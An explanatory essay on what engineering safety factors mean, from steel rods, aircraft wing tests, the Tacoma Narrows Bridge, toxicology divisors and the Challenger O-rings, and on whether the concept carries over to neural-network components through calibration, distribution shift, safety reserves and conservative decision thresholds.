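# What a safety factor could mean for a learned component

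## Safety factors in structures, and what a learned component is

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure could carry to the load its designers expect. Bridges, cranes, boilers and airliners all have one, and building codes and aviation rules set a minimum for it. Neural networks now also do work that lives depend on, but their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Deciding whether such a component can have a safety factor in the same sense as a bridge requires a fairly exact idea of what the factor means for the bridge.

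Take a steel rod hanging from a ceiling with a weight on its lower end. The weight pulls with a force of 200 kilonewtons (about 20 tonnes' worth), and the rod would snap at 300. The pull is the *demand*, meaning what the component has to withstand. The snapping force is the *capacity*, the largest demand the component can withstand without failing. Capacity divided by expected demand gives the *safety factor*, here 1.5. Capacity minus expected demand gives the *safety margin*, here 100 kilonewtons. (Aerospace engineers often use "margin of safety" for something else, the factor minus one, which would be 0.5 for this rod.)

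A safety factor has no units. *Factors of safety* (Dr. Drang, 2025), by a pseudonymous engineer with a doctorate in structural reliability, describes a one-inch wire rope that breaks at 103,400 pounds and carries 20,000. Its factor is about 5.2, whether the loads are measured in pounds or kilograms. A safety margin has units, which suits cases where a ratio would make little sense. *Safe Design*, by the philosopher of technology Hansson (2006), gives the example of the minimum distance between aircraft in flight.

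A hanging rod or rope has basically one way to fail, but a horizontal beam has several. It can bend permanently, twist and buckle sideways, crumple where the metal is thin, or tear loose at its bolts and welds. Each failure needs its own calculation and has its own safety factor, so "the safety factor of the beam" means the smallest of these factors.

### The factor a code requires and the factor a design achieves

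Builders added spare strength long before they used numerical safety factors, which Hansson dates to roughly the second half of the nineteenth century. The earliest use of the term in the *Oxford English Dictionary* is from William Rankine's *A Manual of Applied Mechanics* of 1858. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension. Today the factors vary by trade. Engineers commonly use about 2 for the individual members of a building, where the loads are well understood and neighbouring members can often take over from a weak one. They use 3.5 to 4 for pressure vessels. For aircraft they use only 1.5, because an airliner with a factor of 5 would probably be too heavy to take off.

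Galambos, a professor of civil engineering, describes safety factors as having evolved from past successes and failures and from research on how structures behave. Most were not derived from theory. For aircraft, *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, recounts that designers in the 1920s worked to a nominal factor of 2. The US Air Corps wrote 1.5 into its requirements in 1930, at first only for tail loads, and the 1.5 factor became a formal design requirement in 1934. There was no single reason for the value. Aircraft with roughly that much reserve were already flying safely, and it probably helped that the standard aluminium alloy of the day broke at about 1.5 times the stress at which it began to deform permanently.

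Engineers use "safety factor" inconsistently. It can mean the factor a code requires or the factor a particular design achieves, according to a calculation or a test. The current US rule for large airliners, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), sets the required factor at 1.5. The designer multiplies this factor by the *limit load*, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines as the maximum load expected in service, to get the *ultimate load*. The structure must hold the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

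The safety factor a structure achieves in testing can be above or below the required factor. On 14 January 1995, Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upward until they broke. According to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*, this happened at 154 percent of the maximum expected load, a factor of 1.54 where 1.5 was required. The 777's successor, the 777X, fell just short of its target. The Columbian's *Boeing 777X's fuselage tears open in test* reported that the fuselage skin buckled and tore open at 1.48 times the maximum expected load, 99 percent of the target. The newspaper expected regulators to accept a local reinforcement, backed by analysis, without a second test.

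Ordinary buildings are not tested to destruction like this. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that since most structures never collapse, their real reserves of strength are generally unknown. The achieved safety factor of such a building is therefore calculated rather than measured. For this reason, the definition in Hansson (2010), *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits*, describes the top of the ratio as the largest burden "not believed to cause damage".

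Loads above the expected maximum are rare, but they do occur. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Japan when turbulence put it under a gust load far beyond the design limit. In 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 rolled over above Michigan and fell some 34,000 feet in 63 seconds. It exceeded the airframe's speed limit and lost part of a wing's leading edge, but landed with all 89 people alive. Zipay and his co-authors cite cases of both survival and failure to show why aircraft are given the extra half of strength, and that a load can exceed even that.

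### Partial factors

A single safety factor covers uncertainty about both how heavy the load might get and how weak the material might be. From the 1960s, structural engineers began to measure the two uncertainties separately and split the factor into *partial factors*, which apply to each load and material individually. In the American building standards that Dr. Drang describes, the designer multiplies the *dead load* (the weight of the structure and its fixtures, which hardly changes) by 1.2 and the *live load* on a floor (people, furniture, paper) by 1.6. The designer also multiplies a steel beam's bending strength by 0.90. The beam passes if this reduced strength is enough to carry the increased load.

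This changes which designs pass. Suppose two steel beams each have a strength of 300 units and carry a total load of 200, so both have an overall factor of 1.5. The first carries 140 of dead load and 60 of live load. Its enlarged load is 1.2 × 140 + 1.6 × 60 = 264, which is below its reduced strength of 0.90 × 300 = 270, so it passes. The second carries 120 of dead load and 80 of live load. Its enlarged load is 272, so it fails. More of the second beam's load is live load, which engineers find harder to predict, and the overall factor doesn't reflect that difference.

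Another version of the method starts from pessimistic inputs. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, who also discuss the factors by which toxicologists divide doses from animal tests, describe it like this. The designer takes a strength *R* that only 5 percent of specimens would fall below and a load *S* that only 5 percent of loads would exceed. (Engineers call these *characteristic values*.) The design then has to satisfy

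*S* × γ_S ≤ *R* / γ_R

where γ_S and γ_R are the partial factors for load and strength, each at least 1. Some of the caution now sits in the choice of *S* and *R*, and some in the γs. A factor quoted without its inputs is therefore hard to interpret: 1.5 on top of average strength and average load is a much weaker promise than 1.5 on top of two pessimistic values.

### From a factor to a probability

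After dividing up the factor, a natural next step is to treat load and strength as random quantities and ask how often load will exceed strength. Dr. Drang draws them as two humps on the same axis, with load on the left and strength on the right. The more the humps overlap, the more likely failure is. A bigger factor moves the humps apart. Better knowledge of either quantity narrows its hump, which also reduces the overlap.

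The *reliability index*, written β, puts this into one number. Call the capacity *C* and the demand *D*. The rod fails when *C* − *D* drops below zero. On average *C* − *D* equals the mean capacity minus the mean demand, and if the two vary independently of each other, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. So the distance between the average situation and failure, counted in standard deviations, is

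β = (mean capacity − mean demand) / √(variance of capacity + variance of demand)

If both quantities also follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

Now suppose the rod's capacity and the demand on it both vary. Their means are 300 and 200, as before, and their standard deviations are 30 and 20. Then β = (300 − 200) / √(30² + 20²), or about 2.8. The table compares this rod with two others.

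| Capacity (mean ± standard deviation) | Demand (mean ± standard deviation) | Safety factor | β | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ± 30 | 200 ± 20 | 1.5 | 2.8 | about 1 in 360 |
| 300 ± 15 | 200 ± 10 | 1.5 | 5.5 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 250 ± 15 | 200 ± 10 | 1.25 | 2.8 | about 1 in 360 |

The first two rods both have a safety factor of 1.5, but one is nearly 200,000 times more likely to break than the other. The third rod has a different factor from the first but is equally reliable. Someone who knows only that a rod's safety factor is 1.5 therefore can't tell how likely it is to break.

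The first row is also plausible. In *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, Acar, Kale and Haftka estimate that a safety factor of 1.5 on its own corresponds to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, which is too high for any airline to operate. Passenger aircraft are much safer than that because their builders are also conservative at every other stage.

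All this makes a strong case for dropping the factor and designing to a probability. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that because strength and load both vary, their ratio varies too, and a single value gives only the middle of its distribution. It concludes that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety, and that it also allows a fair comparison between a structure that has backup members and one that has none. Latcha and Der Hovanesian (1992), in *Links between the factor-of-safety and the reliability methods of design*, connected the two approaches with formulas that estimate a part's reliability from the variation in its strength and in the stresses on it. Elishakoff (2004), in *Safety Factors and Reliability*, warns that factors can give a false feeling of security, but he recommends combining them with probabilities where those are needed.

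Failure happens in the tails of the distributions, where an unusually weak rod meets an unusually heavy load and test data are thinnest. If we keep every mean and standard deviation in the table's second row but replace the bell curves with lognormal curves, which are slightly skewed and equally accepted in engineering, the probability of failure falls from about 1 in 70 million to about 1 in 210 million. An engineer could not tell from a few dozen test specimens which curve was right. Hansson calls this problem *distribution arbitrariness* and considers it a major reason why engineers keep using safety factors even against hazards that they would, in theory, rather treat with probabilities. The differences can be much larger than a factor of three. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* finds that two roughly equally justifiable sets of probabilistic rules can imply costs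 of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude, and it calls for a standard code to settle the choice by convention.

### What the reserve is for

Hansson, drawing on standard accounts of structural mechanics, gives five sources of failure for which safety factors are meant to compensate:

1. loads higher than the designer foresaw;
2. material worse than the designer foresaw;
3. an imperfect theory of the way the structure fails;
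4. a way of failing that nobody knows about, like the wind-driven motion that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940;
5. human error, for instance in the design.

The first two are matters of variation, and β handles them reasonably well except in the tails of the distributions. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in how someone uses it. Hansson argues that a calculation cannot correct itself for the possibility that it is wrong, and this is hard to refute.

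Not every engineer would accept that list. The NASA paper gives a much shorter one for the aircraft factor, which covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are within tolerance but slightly thinner than the analysis assumed. Zipay and his colleagues flatly deny that the factor covers errors in the analysis, poor design, scatter in material properties or manufacturing mistakes, though the spare strength may, by luck, save a part with a misdrilled hole.

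Some of this disagreement is about how engineers classify risks. Aerospace engineers account for material scatter by using strength values with a stated statistical basis, and for factory mistakes through inspection, so the safety factor doesn't need to cover either. The classification doesn't change the structure, but it matters in practice because margin already set aside for storms can't also cover a bad computer model. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing about European building codes, think the greatest danger to the public is gross error in design or construction, and that too much attention to fine adjustments of partial factors hides it.

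Hansson's last three sources also carry the argument against going fully probabilistic. Decision theorists separate *risk*, where the probabilities are known, from *uncertainty*, where they are unknown or too vague to use. A roulette table is the textbook case of risk. Engineering has a good deal of the other kind, and some of it comes from people: drivers have been known to brake later in cars with better brakes, and no designer could have put a sensible probability on that in advance. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and for judging how much a given safety measure achieves. In most applications, though, it can't deliver an objective probability of failure, and against dangers that have no meaningful probability they consider safety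 factors indispensable. (Hansson makes a parallel case for multiple independent safety barriers.)

A probabilist could reply that the theory's own error can be given a probability too. In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder accepts that a Bayesian approach, in which probabilities express degrees of belief, should in principle be able to include every uncertainty, although he notes that current practice still relies on other safety concepts. In the second row of the table, the rod's probability of failure is 1 in 70 million. If the formula for the rod's strength also has an error with a standard deviation of 30, a tenth of the capacity, then β = 100 / √(15² + 10² + 30²) = 100 / 35, or about 2.9, and the probability of failure rises to roughly 1 in 470.

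The probabilist can and should include this doubt, but doing so changes the answer by a factor of about 150,000, and the answer then depends almost entirely on the 30, which is a guess. This kind of doubt is called *epistemic uncertainty*. It comes from missing knowledge, unlike known random variation such as the scatter between one rod and the next. Testing more similar rods gives a better estimate of the scatter, but it may not help if the theory omits something.

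Doorn and Hansson seem right that a reserve is needed here that no calculated probability can replace, but their argument doesn't show that any particular reserve is large enough. A factor of 1.5 is enough if the formula overstates the rod's strength by a fifth, since the true capacity is then 250 against a demand of 200, but not if it overstates the strength by 60 percent. Whoever picks the factor needs some idea of how large such errors tend to get, and for steel that idea comes from a century and a half of structures that stood or failed.

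In practice engineers mix the two approaches. In *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, Larsen and Raju recommend partial factors to the aerospace industry, arguing that these combine both approaches because engineers set them through intensive studies of how loads and strengths vary. Since 2024, the American airliner rule has also mixed the two when setting the factor a structure needs after an onboard system fails in flight. The required factor depends on how probable the failed state is, and if the failure occurs more often than once in a thousand flight hours, the full 1.5 applies for the rest of the flight.

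### What a learned component is

A *learned component* is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. For example, a car's camera software might use a neural network to label what is ahead as a pedestrian, a cyclist or an empty road. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at more or less random values. During *training*, a program feeds in a picture with a known label, measures how wrong the network's answer was, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. It repeats this over a very large number of pictures. The developers then test the trained network on labelled pictures that they kept out of the training.

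Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are first trained by the same procedure. The labels come from the training text itself, because the task is to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Developers then train the models further on how to respond to people.

What comes out of such a network is a set of *scores*. The car's network produces one raw number per label, say 4 for pedestrian and 1 each for cyclist and empty road. A standard formula called softmax turns these into positive shares that add up to one. For a label *i* with raw number *z*ᵢ, the share is

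*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all labels *j*)

which gives about 0.91 for pedestrian and 0.045 for each of the others. These look like probabilities, but nothing in the formula guarantees that they behave like probabilities. A model has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that of all the answers it gives with a score of 0.9, about nine in ten are correct.

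Developers can check calibration and accuracy only on data they have, and the results hold for data of that kind. A network trained and tested on pictures from dry Californian streets may later be used in snow, or with a new model of camera that has slightly different colours. A difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use is a *distribution shift*. It can make both accuracy and calibration worse while the scores stay as high as before.

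Epistemic uncertainty is present here too, and the scores don't separate it from the ordinary kind. The network might give "pedestrian" a score of 0.5 on two pictures. One shows a blurred shape at dusk, of a sort that was common in the training data and turned out to be a pedestrian about half the time, so the 0.5 matches a known frequency. The other shows someone on stilts in a carnival costume, and the training data had nothing like it. Here the 0.5 gives very little information and could as easily have been 0.91, because softmax always divides its whole total among the labels it has and reserves none for unfamiliar things.

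## What a safety factor needs in order to mean something

Suppose the car brakes whenever its network gives "pedestrian" a score above 0.25. The person on stilts scores 0.5, twice what braking requires, and it would be easy to call that a safety factor of 2. But any two numbers in the same units have a ratio. The steel rod's 1.5 is useful only because several other things are true of steel rods, which engineers rarely need to spell out. They amount to five conditions. (The list is a synthesis, not an established standard.)

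1. *Common scale*: demand and capacity are amounts of the same thing, such as kilonewtons of pull.
2. *Consistent direction*: more demand never helps, and more capacity never hurts.
3. *Measurable capacity*: someone can measure the capacity, or at least put a lower limit on it.
4. *Independence*: neither quantity changes in response to the other, or because someone is measuring it.
5. *Small enough errors*: the mistakes in both estimates are small enough for the factor to cover.

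The rod passes. A pull of 200 kilonewtons is on the same scale as a breaking force of 300, a lighter weight is always safer, and a laboratory can pull similar rods apart to see when they break. The weight doesn't get heavier because the rod is strong, and steel breaks at the same force whether or not an inspector is in the room. (Restaurants, by contrast, are cleanest on the day of an announced inspection.)

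If the designer overestimates the capacity by a factor *p* and underestimates the demand by a factor *q*, the rod holds only if the calculated safety factor is larger than *p* × *q*. A safety factor of 1.5 covers an error of 1.2 on each side, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, but not an error of 1.25 on each side, because 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56.

### Tacoma Narrows

Steel structures can violate these conditions too. On 7 November 1940, the new suspension bridge over the Tacoma Narrows, in Washington State, twisted apart in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for 120, according to the engineering magazine STRUCTURE. The force of a steady wind grows roughly with the square of its speed, so the bridge had a safety factor of about 8 against steady wind when it fell.

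The federal board of inquiry into the Tacoma Narrows Bridge failure concluded that the bridge could safely resist every static force designers usually considered, but that criteria for static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints the board's conclusions.

Experts still argue over the details, but the main explanation for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse is *flutter*. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, by Washington State's transport department (WSDOT), explains that once the deck began to twist, the twisting changed the airflow around it, and the swirling air pushed the deck further in the direction it was already moving. The wind supplied the energy, and the deck's motion controlled the force. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, report that later work rejects the explanation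 in many textbooks, which is resonance, where gusts happen to arrive in time with a structure's natural swing. It does so because the amplification of the twisting rises steadily with wind speed instead of peaking at one speed.

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reduce the twisting to a short formula. Its peaks grow or shrink over time *t* in proportion to e^(*kt*), where

*k* = (push from the moving air − damping by the structure) / 2

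The push depends on the wind speed. Below some critical speed *k* is negative and the twisting dies away, and above it *k* is positive. Suppose *k* is −0.001 per second just below the critical speed and +0.001 just above. After an hour below it, a twist of 1 degree has shrunk to about 0.03 degrees. After an hour above it, the twist has grown to about 37 degrees. (In reality other effects slow the growth, though at Tacoma they didn't stop it.)

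The factor of 8 measured resistance to a steady push, so it gave no protection against flutter. Stronger steel would have done little to prevent flutter. Flutter also violates independence, since the moving deck helped produce its own load. Engineers get around both problems by measuring demand as wind speed, which a bridge doesn't affect, and capacity as the wind speed at which flutter starts. On that scale, the bridge's factor was below 1 on the day it collapsed. Designers now test models in wind tunnels, and WSDOT notes that the US government requires this for every bridge built with federal money.

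So engineers can set a meaningful safety factor against flutter, but only if they know about flutter. By 1940 the profession had mostly forgotten the danger. Wind had wrecked light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but the last major failure was in 1889, and by the 1930s the leading designers paid little attention to the forces responsible.

Even wind speed works as a scale only for some kinds of motion. The bridge also bounced up and down, and stronger wind didn't reliably make the bouncing worse. STRUCTURE mentions oscillations of 4 feet in winds of 3 to 4 miles an hour, and a deck that sometimes stayed still in winds of up to 35. Finding the deck calm at 30 miles an hour therefore wouldn't have shown that it would be calm at 4.

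### The toxicologist's factor of 100

Toxicologists also use safety factors. In *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006) found that toxicologists and engineers had similar problems with them, and saw no sign that the two groups had previously communicated.

Toxicologists usually can't measure the safe dose of a chemical for people directly, because they aren't allowed to poison volunteers. Instead, they take the highest dose that did animals no observable harm and divide it. Clausen and Cantwell list the usual divisors, which include 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Together these make 100, so a dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight that did rats no observable harm becomes 0.5 for people. Toxicologists divide again if the study was too short or didn't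 look for enough kinds of harm, and the divisor for such gaps in the data can be as high as 100.

The rod's safety factor separates the demand from a capacity that someone measured on the same kind of steel, but in toxicology the factor stands in for a measurement that nobody has made. Part of the factor of 10 for species differences is a conversion from rats to people and part is reserve, and nobody knows the split. If people are ten times as sensitive as rats to some chemical, the conversion uses up the whole 10 and leaves no reserve. Better knowledge therefore doesn't always justify a smaller factor. Clausen and Cantwell point out that toxicologists might learn that people are far more sensitive than rats to a substance, and then need a factor larger than 10.

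They illustrate the risk with invented numbers. Tests on rats put the highest dose that doesn't cause blindness at 4 milligrams per kilogram, with a statistical range of 2 to 7.3. People are between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive as rats. Dividing by the usual 10 gives a safe dose of 0.4. But if the true figure for rats is 2 and people are 13 times as sensitive, the real limit is 2/13, or about 0.15. The estimate of 4 is then too high by a factor of 26, and the divisor covers only a factor of 10. Also dividing by the second factor of 10, which is meant to protect sensitive people, would cover the error but leave them a margin of less than 4.

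Dividing a dose also assumes that less is always safer. Clausen and Cantwell state this assumption and note that toxicologists dispute it, since some substances may cause more of a certain harm at a low dose than at a higher one (an effect called *hormesis*). Iron is a more familiar exception, because too much is poisonous but someone who ate only a hundredth of the safe maximum would become anaemic.

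A developer who tests a network on dry streets and asks for extra accuracy to allow for snow is using the kind of safety factor toxicologists use. This may well be sensible, but tests on dry streets can't show how much extra accuracy to ask for, so the developer has to base that amount on something else.

### "A safety factor of three"

Measuring something that looks like capacity isn't always enough to make a safety factor meaningful. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, describes a safety factor that NASA officials calculated from real measurements. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth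 of one full radius. Officials divided the depth of the cut by the depth of the erosion and claimed a safety factor of three.

Both depths were on the same scale, and deeper was certainly worse. But a depth of one radius wasn't the ring's capacity, because gas had leaked past the seals, which showed that a ring could fail with little or no erosion. The demand was also uncertain, since the design expected no erosion and nobody understood why it was worse on some flights than on others. The formula officials relied on to predict erosion was off by as much as a factor of two, in either direction, on the data it was fitted to. An error that large cuts the claimed safety factor of 3 to 1.5, which has to cover everything else, including the unpredictable strength of the gas jet. Feynman concluded that there had been no safety factor at all, just as a bridge has none if a beam cracks a third of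 the way through under its expected load.

The shuttle's main engines had a related problem. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify, a factor of 2. For certain turbine blades, NASA later set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full power, the time at which inspectors had found the earliest crack, so the factor had dropped to 1. Newer tests then produced cracks at 1,150 seconds, which lowered the factor to 0.84. The defence was that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

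Feynman conceded that this might be true, because cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. But a component's capacity depends on what counts as failure. For the car's network, failure might mean missing a pedestrian in one picture, missing the same pedestrian for a full second, or hitting someone.

### The argument that software can't have one

Slides from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, list the margin that bridge builders use, 3 to 6 times the calculated load, and follow it with the question of what computer science's version would be. Two older essays contain a reason to think that there isn't one. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, was explaining why he had resigned from a panel that advised the American missile defence programme. Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, was arguing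 about how universities should teach programming. Put together, their argument goes like this:

1. Within its working range, a physical machine responds to a small change with a small change. A violinist whose finger is slightly off plays slightly out of tune.
2. A few tests are therefore good evidence about everything between them. If a hammer works on the smallest nail and on the largest, people trust it with the nails in between.
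3. Software can respond to a small change with a change of any size. A single wrong bit may be disastrous.
4. Software has far too many possible states for anyone to test them all.
5. A passed test therefore guarantees nothing about similar cases, and there is no useful way to say which cases are similar.

The same argument applies to safety factors. A program's capacity would be how far conditions can move from a tested case before the program fails, and if the argument holds, no such distance exists.

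An engineer needs a limit on how steep a system's response can get, and continuity alone doesn't provide one. Parnas therefore puts the point about physical machines too strongly when he writes that a system described by continuous functions "can contain no hidden surprises". The formula for flutter is continuous, yet a slight rise in wind speed increases the twist from 0.03 degrees to 37.

How much a single wrong bit matters depends on which bit it is. Computers often store a number such as 0.5 in 32 bits. Flipping the last bit changes the number by about 0.00000006, while flipping one near the front turns it into a number 39 digits long. Error correction also seems to matter more than Dijkstra allows when he says it makes no essential difference to his picture. A memory that keeps five copies of every bit and goes with the majority can survive two wrong copies but not three. If its designers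 expect at most one, it has a safety factor of 2, with load and capacity both counted in wrong copies and a capacity that anyone can prove. But the copies protect stored data only against stray faults, not against mistakes in the program itself, which were the main worry in both essays.

### Whether it applies to neural networks

The argument from discontinuity doesn't carry over as it stands to neural networks, even though they run as software. Every step of a network's arithmetic is continuous, including the common step of replacing negative numbers with zero, so apart from rounding, the scores change gradually as the picture changes. The label does change abruptly at some point, from "pedestrian" to "empty road", but so does a rod when it breaks.

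Steepness is the real difficulty. Take a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which is 10,000 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Say "pedestrian" leads the other labels by 3 points of raw score, as in the earlier example of 4 against 1. Say also that around this picture each pixel affects the lead with a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by 0.01 mostly cancels out. It typically shifts the lead by

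0.05 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.05

which is harmless. But if someone picks the direction for each pixel so that every shift hurts, the lead drops by

0.05 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 5

and the network no longer reports a pedestrian. Few people would notice either change to the picture. The weights are made up but the effect is real: Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, cite earlier work in which changes too small for the human eye fooled networks.

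A weaker version of the old argument therefore survives. If the network gets a picture right with a clear lead, its answer stays right for all pictures within some distance of that one. A proved limit on steepness (a *Lipschitz bound*) would give a minimum for that distance, but the distance may be too short to be useful. Testing can't cover the remaining pictures, because with 256 shades of grey there are about 10^24,082 different pictures of this size. Parnas made an exception for computer hardware, which also has huge numbers of states, because it consists of many copies of a few small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. A network also repeats a basic operation, but each copy has its own weights, so engineers would learn little about the others by testing one.

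Dijkstra's doubt that we can find a scale on which small changes have small effects also still partly applies. Heavy snow changes nearly every pixel but shouldn't change the network's answer, while a few dark pixels in the distance may be a child, which should change it. A network has a capacity if distance is counted in pixels, but the demands a street places on it can't be neatly measured that way.

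### Safety reserves in machine learning

The first direct translation of the safety factor into machine learning appears to be the one in Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, which Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, took up again. They start from the mechanical definitions and use *safety reserves* as a common name for factors and margins. What the developer doesn't know about the conditions of use they call θ (theta). It might stand for a dry road or a snowy one. *R*(*h*, θ) is the *risk* of a model *h* under those conditions, meaning the average cost of its mistakes. *R*\*(θ) is the risk of the best model that someone could have chosen who knew θ in advance. The developer looks for the model that makes the worst-case ratio

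max over θ of *R*(*h*, θ) / *R*\*(θ)

as small as possible. The version that corresponds to a margin uses the difference *R*(*h*, θ) − *R*\*(θ) instead.

Suppose every mistake costs the same, so that risk is simply the error rate, and there are two models to choose from.

| | Errors on dry roads | Errors in snow | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible for each condition | 1% | 8% | | |
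| Model A | 2% | 12% | 2 (dry) | 4 points (snow) |
| Model B | 1.5% | 14% | 1.75 (snow) | 6 points (snow) |

Model B has the lower worst-case ratio, but model A has the lower worst-case difference. Suppose the best possible model for dry roads would make errors on only 0.01 percent of pictures. A's worst ratio then rises from 2 to 200, and B's from 1.75 to 150. Neither model has got any worse, but performance in snow no longer affects which one has the lower worst ratio. If the best possible error rate were zero, the ratio would be undefined. The difference is much steadier, and A's worst case stays at 4 points.

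Both versions compare two error rates, and neither includes a demand or a capacity. A higher factor is better for a rod, and a rod with a factor of 1 is about to break, but here a ratio of 1 is the best possible result. In fog so thick that even the best possible model would miss 30 percent of pedestrians, a model that also misses 30 percent gets a perfect ratio of 1 and difference of 0, but nobody should let it drive. *R*\* is also hard to measure, because a developer can rarely be sure of having found the best possible model. If a better one exists, the calculated ratio is too low, so the error always makes the model look better than it is.

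The proposal keeps part of a safety factor's original purpose. Judging a model by its worst conditions guards against cases whose probability nobody knows, and Doorn and Hansson considered safety factors indispensable for that. Varshney gives the example of a medical model that doctors will use on only a handful of patients, where the largest error matters more than the average. But this guards only against conditions the developer thought to include, so it would probably miss a person on stilts.

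Varshney and Alemzadeh also describe a "different sort of safety factor" for fairness, which caps the risk of harm to a protected group at 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. The rule is reasonable, but it too compares two rates of harm, so a model that harms 40 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other would pass.

The distance between an input and the *decision boundary*, where the model's answer flips, might be a closer match for the rod's spare strength. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept this distance as a sign of confidence where training examples are plentiful. They call it "fairly meaningless" where examples are sparse, because the boundary's position there may depend entirely on assumptions built into the model.

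*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety margin for self-driving cars differently, as the difference between a model's performance on its training set and its performance in the open world. A network that is right 99 percent of the time in training and 94 percent in traffic has a margin of 5 points. A larger margin makes a rod safer, but here a smaller margin is better, and a network that is right only 60 percent of the time in both places has the ideal margin of zero. The gap is useful because it shows how much performance a model loses between training and the street. But developers can measure it only once the network is in use, and it doesn't show how much worse conditions could get before the network fails. The paper lists techniques for narrowing the gap under "Enhancing Performance and Robustness", which describes them better than "safety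 margin" does.

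## Conservative decision thresholds and enlarged predictions

A car that brakes at a pedestrian score of 0.25 instead of 0.5 does so because hitting someone is much worse than braking for nothing. These two costs determine where the threshold should be. Let *p* be the probability that a pedestrian is ahead, *c*(miss) the cost of driving on when there is one, and *c*(false alarm) the cost of braking when there isn't. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*(false alarm), and driving on has an expected cost of *p* × *c*(miss). Braking is therefore cheaper when

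*p* > *c*(false alarm) / (*c*(false alarm) + *c*(miss))

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. If a miss is only 3 times as bad, it is 0.25.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version in which correct decisions can also have costs and benefits. In one example, a bank decides whether to refuse a credit card purchase. Refusing gains the bank $20 if the purchase is fraudulent and loses it $20 in annoyance if it isn't. Approving loses the whole amount if the purchase is fraudulent and otherwise earns 2 percent of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase when the probability of fraud is above about 15 percent, and a $1,000 purchase when it is above about 4 percent. It will often be right to refuse purchases that are almost certainly legitimate.

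A threshold of 0.01 has no reserve in it, even though it looks very cautious. It is the rule that minimizes expected loss when the probabilities are exactly right, just as a rod with a capacity of 200 is the cheapest rod for a load of exactly 200.

### A factor on the probability

To add a reserve, the designer can multiply the network's estimate by a factor *k* before comparing it with the threshold. Call the estimate *p̂* and the threshold *t*. The car now brakes when

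*k* × *p̂* ≥ *t*

Suppose the network never understates the probability by more than a factor of *k*, so that *p* ≤ *k* × *p̂*. Then whenever the true probability is at least *t*, *k* × *p̂* is too, and the car brakes. With *t* = 0.01 and *k* = 5, the car brakes when the estimate is 0.002 or higher. If the true probability is 0.01, the car brakes at an estimate of 0.003 but not at one of 0.001, which is too low by more than a factor of 5.

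This protection makes some decisions worse when the network is right. At a correct estimate of 0.002, the car brakes with an expected loss of 0.998 false alarms, about five times the expected loss of 0.198 from driving on. The reserve also can't be identified from the threshold alone. A designer who trusted the network completely but considered a miss 499 times as bad as a false alarm would choose the same threshold of 0.002 with no reserve.

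In some cases there is a good reason for a particular *k*. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when one class becomes more common and nothing else changes. Say 1 percent of the training pictures contained a pedestrian, but near a school 10 percent do. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by (0.10 / 0.90) / (0.01 / 0.99) = 11. An estimate of 0.002 should have been about 0.022, and a *k* of 11 covers the error for every estimate. (A designer who knew the figures would do better to correct the estimate itself.)

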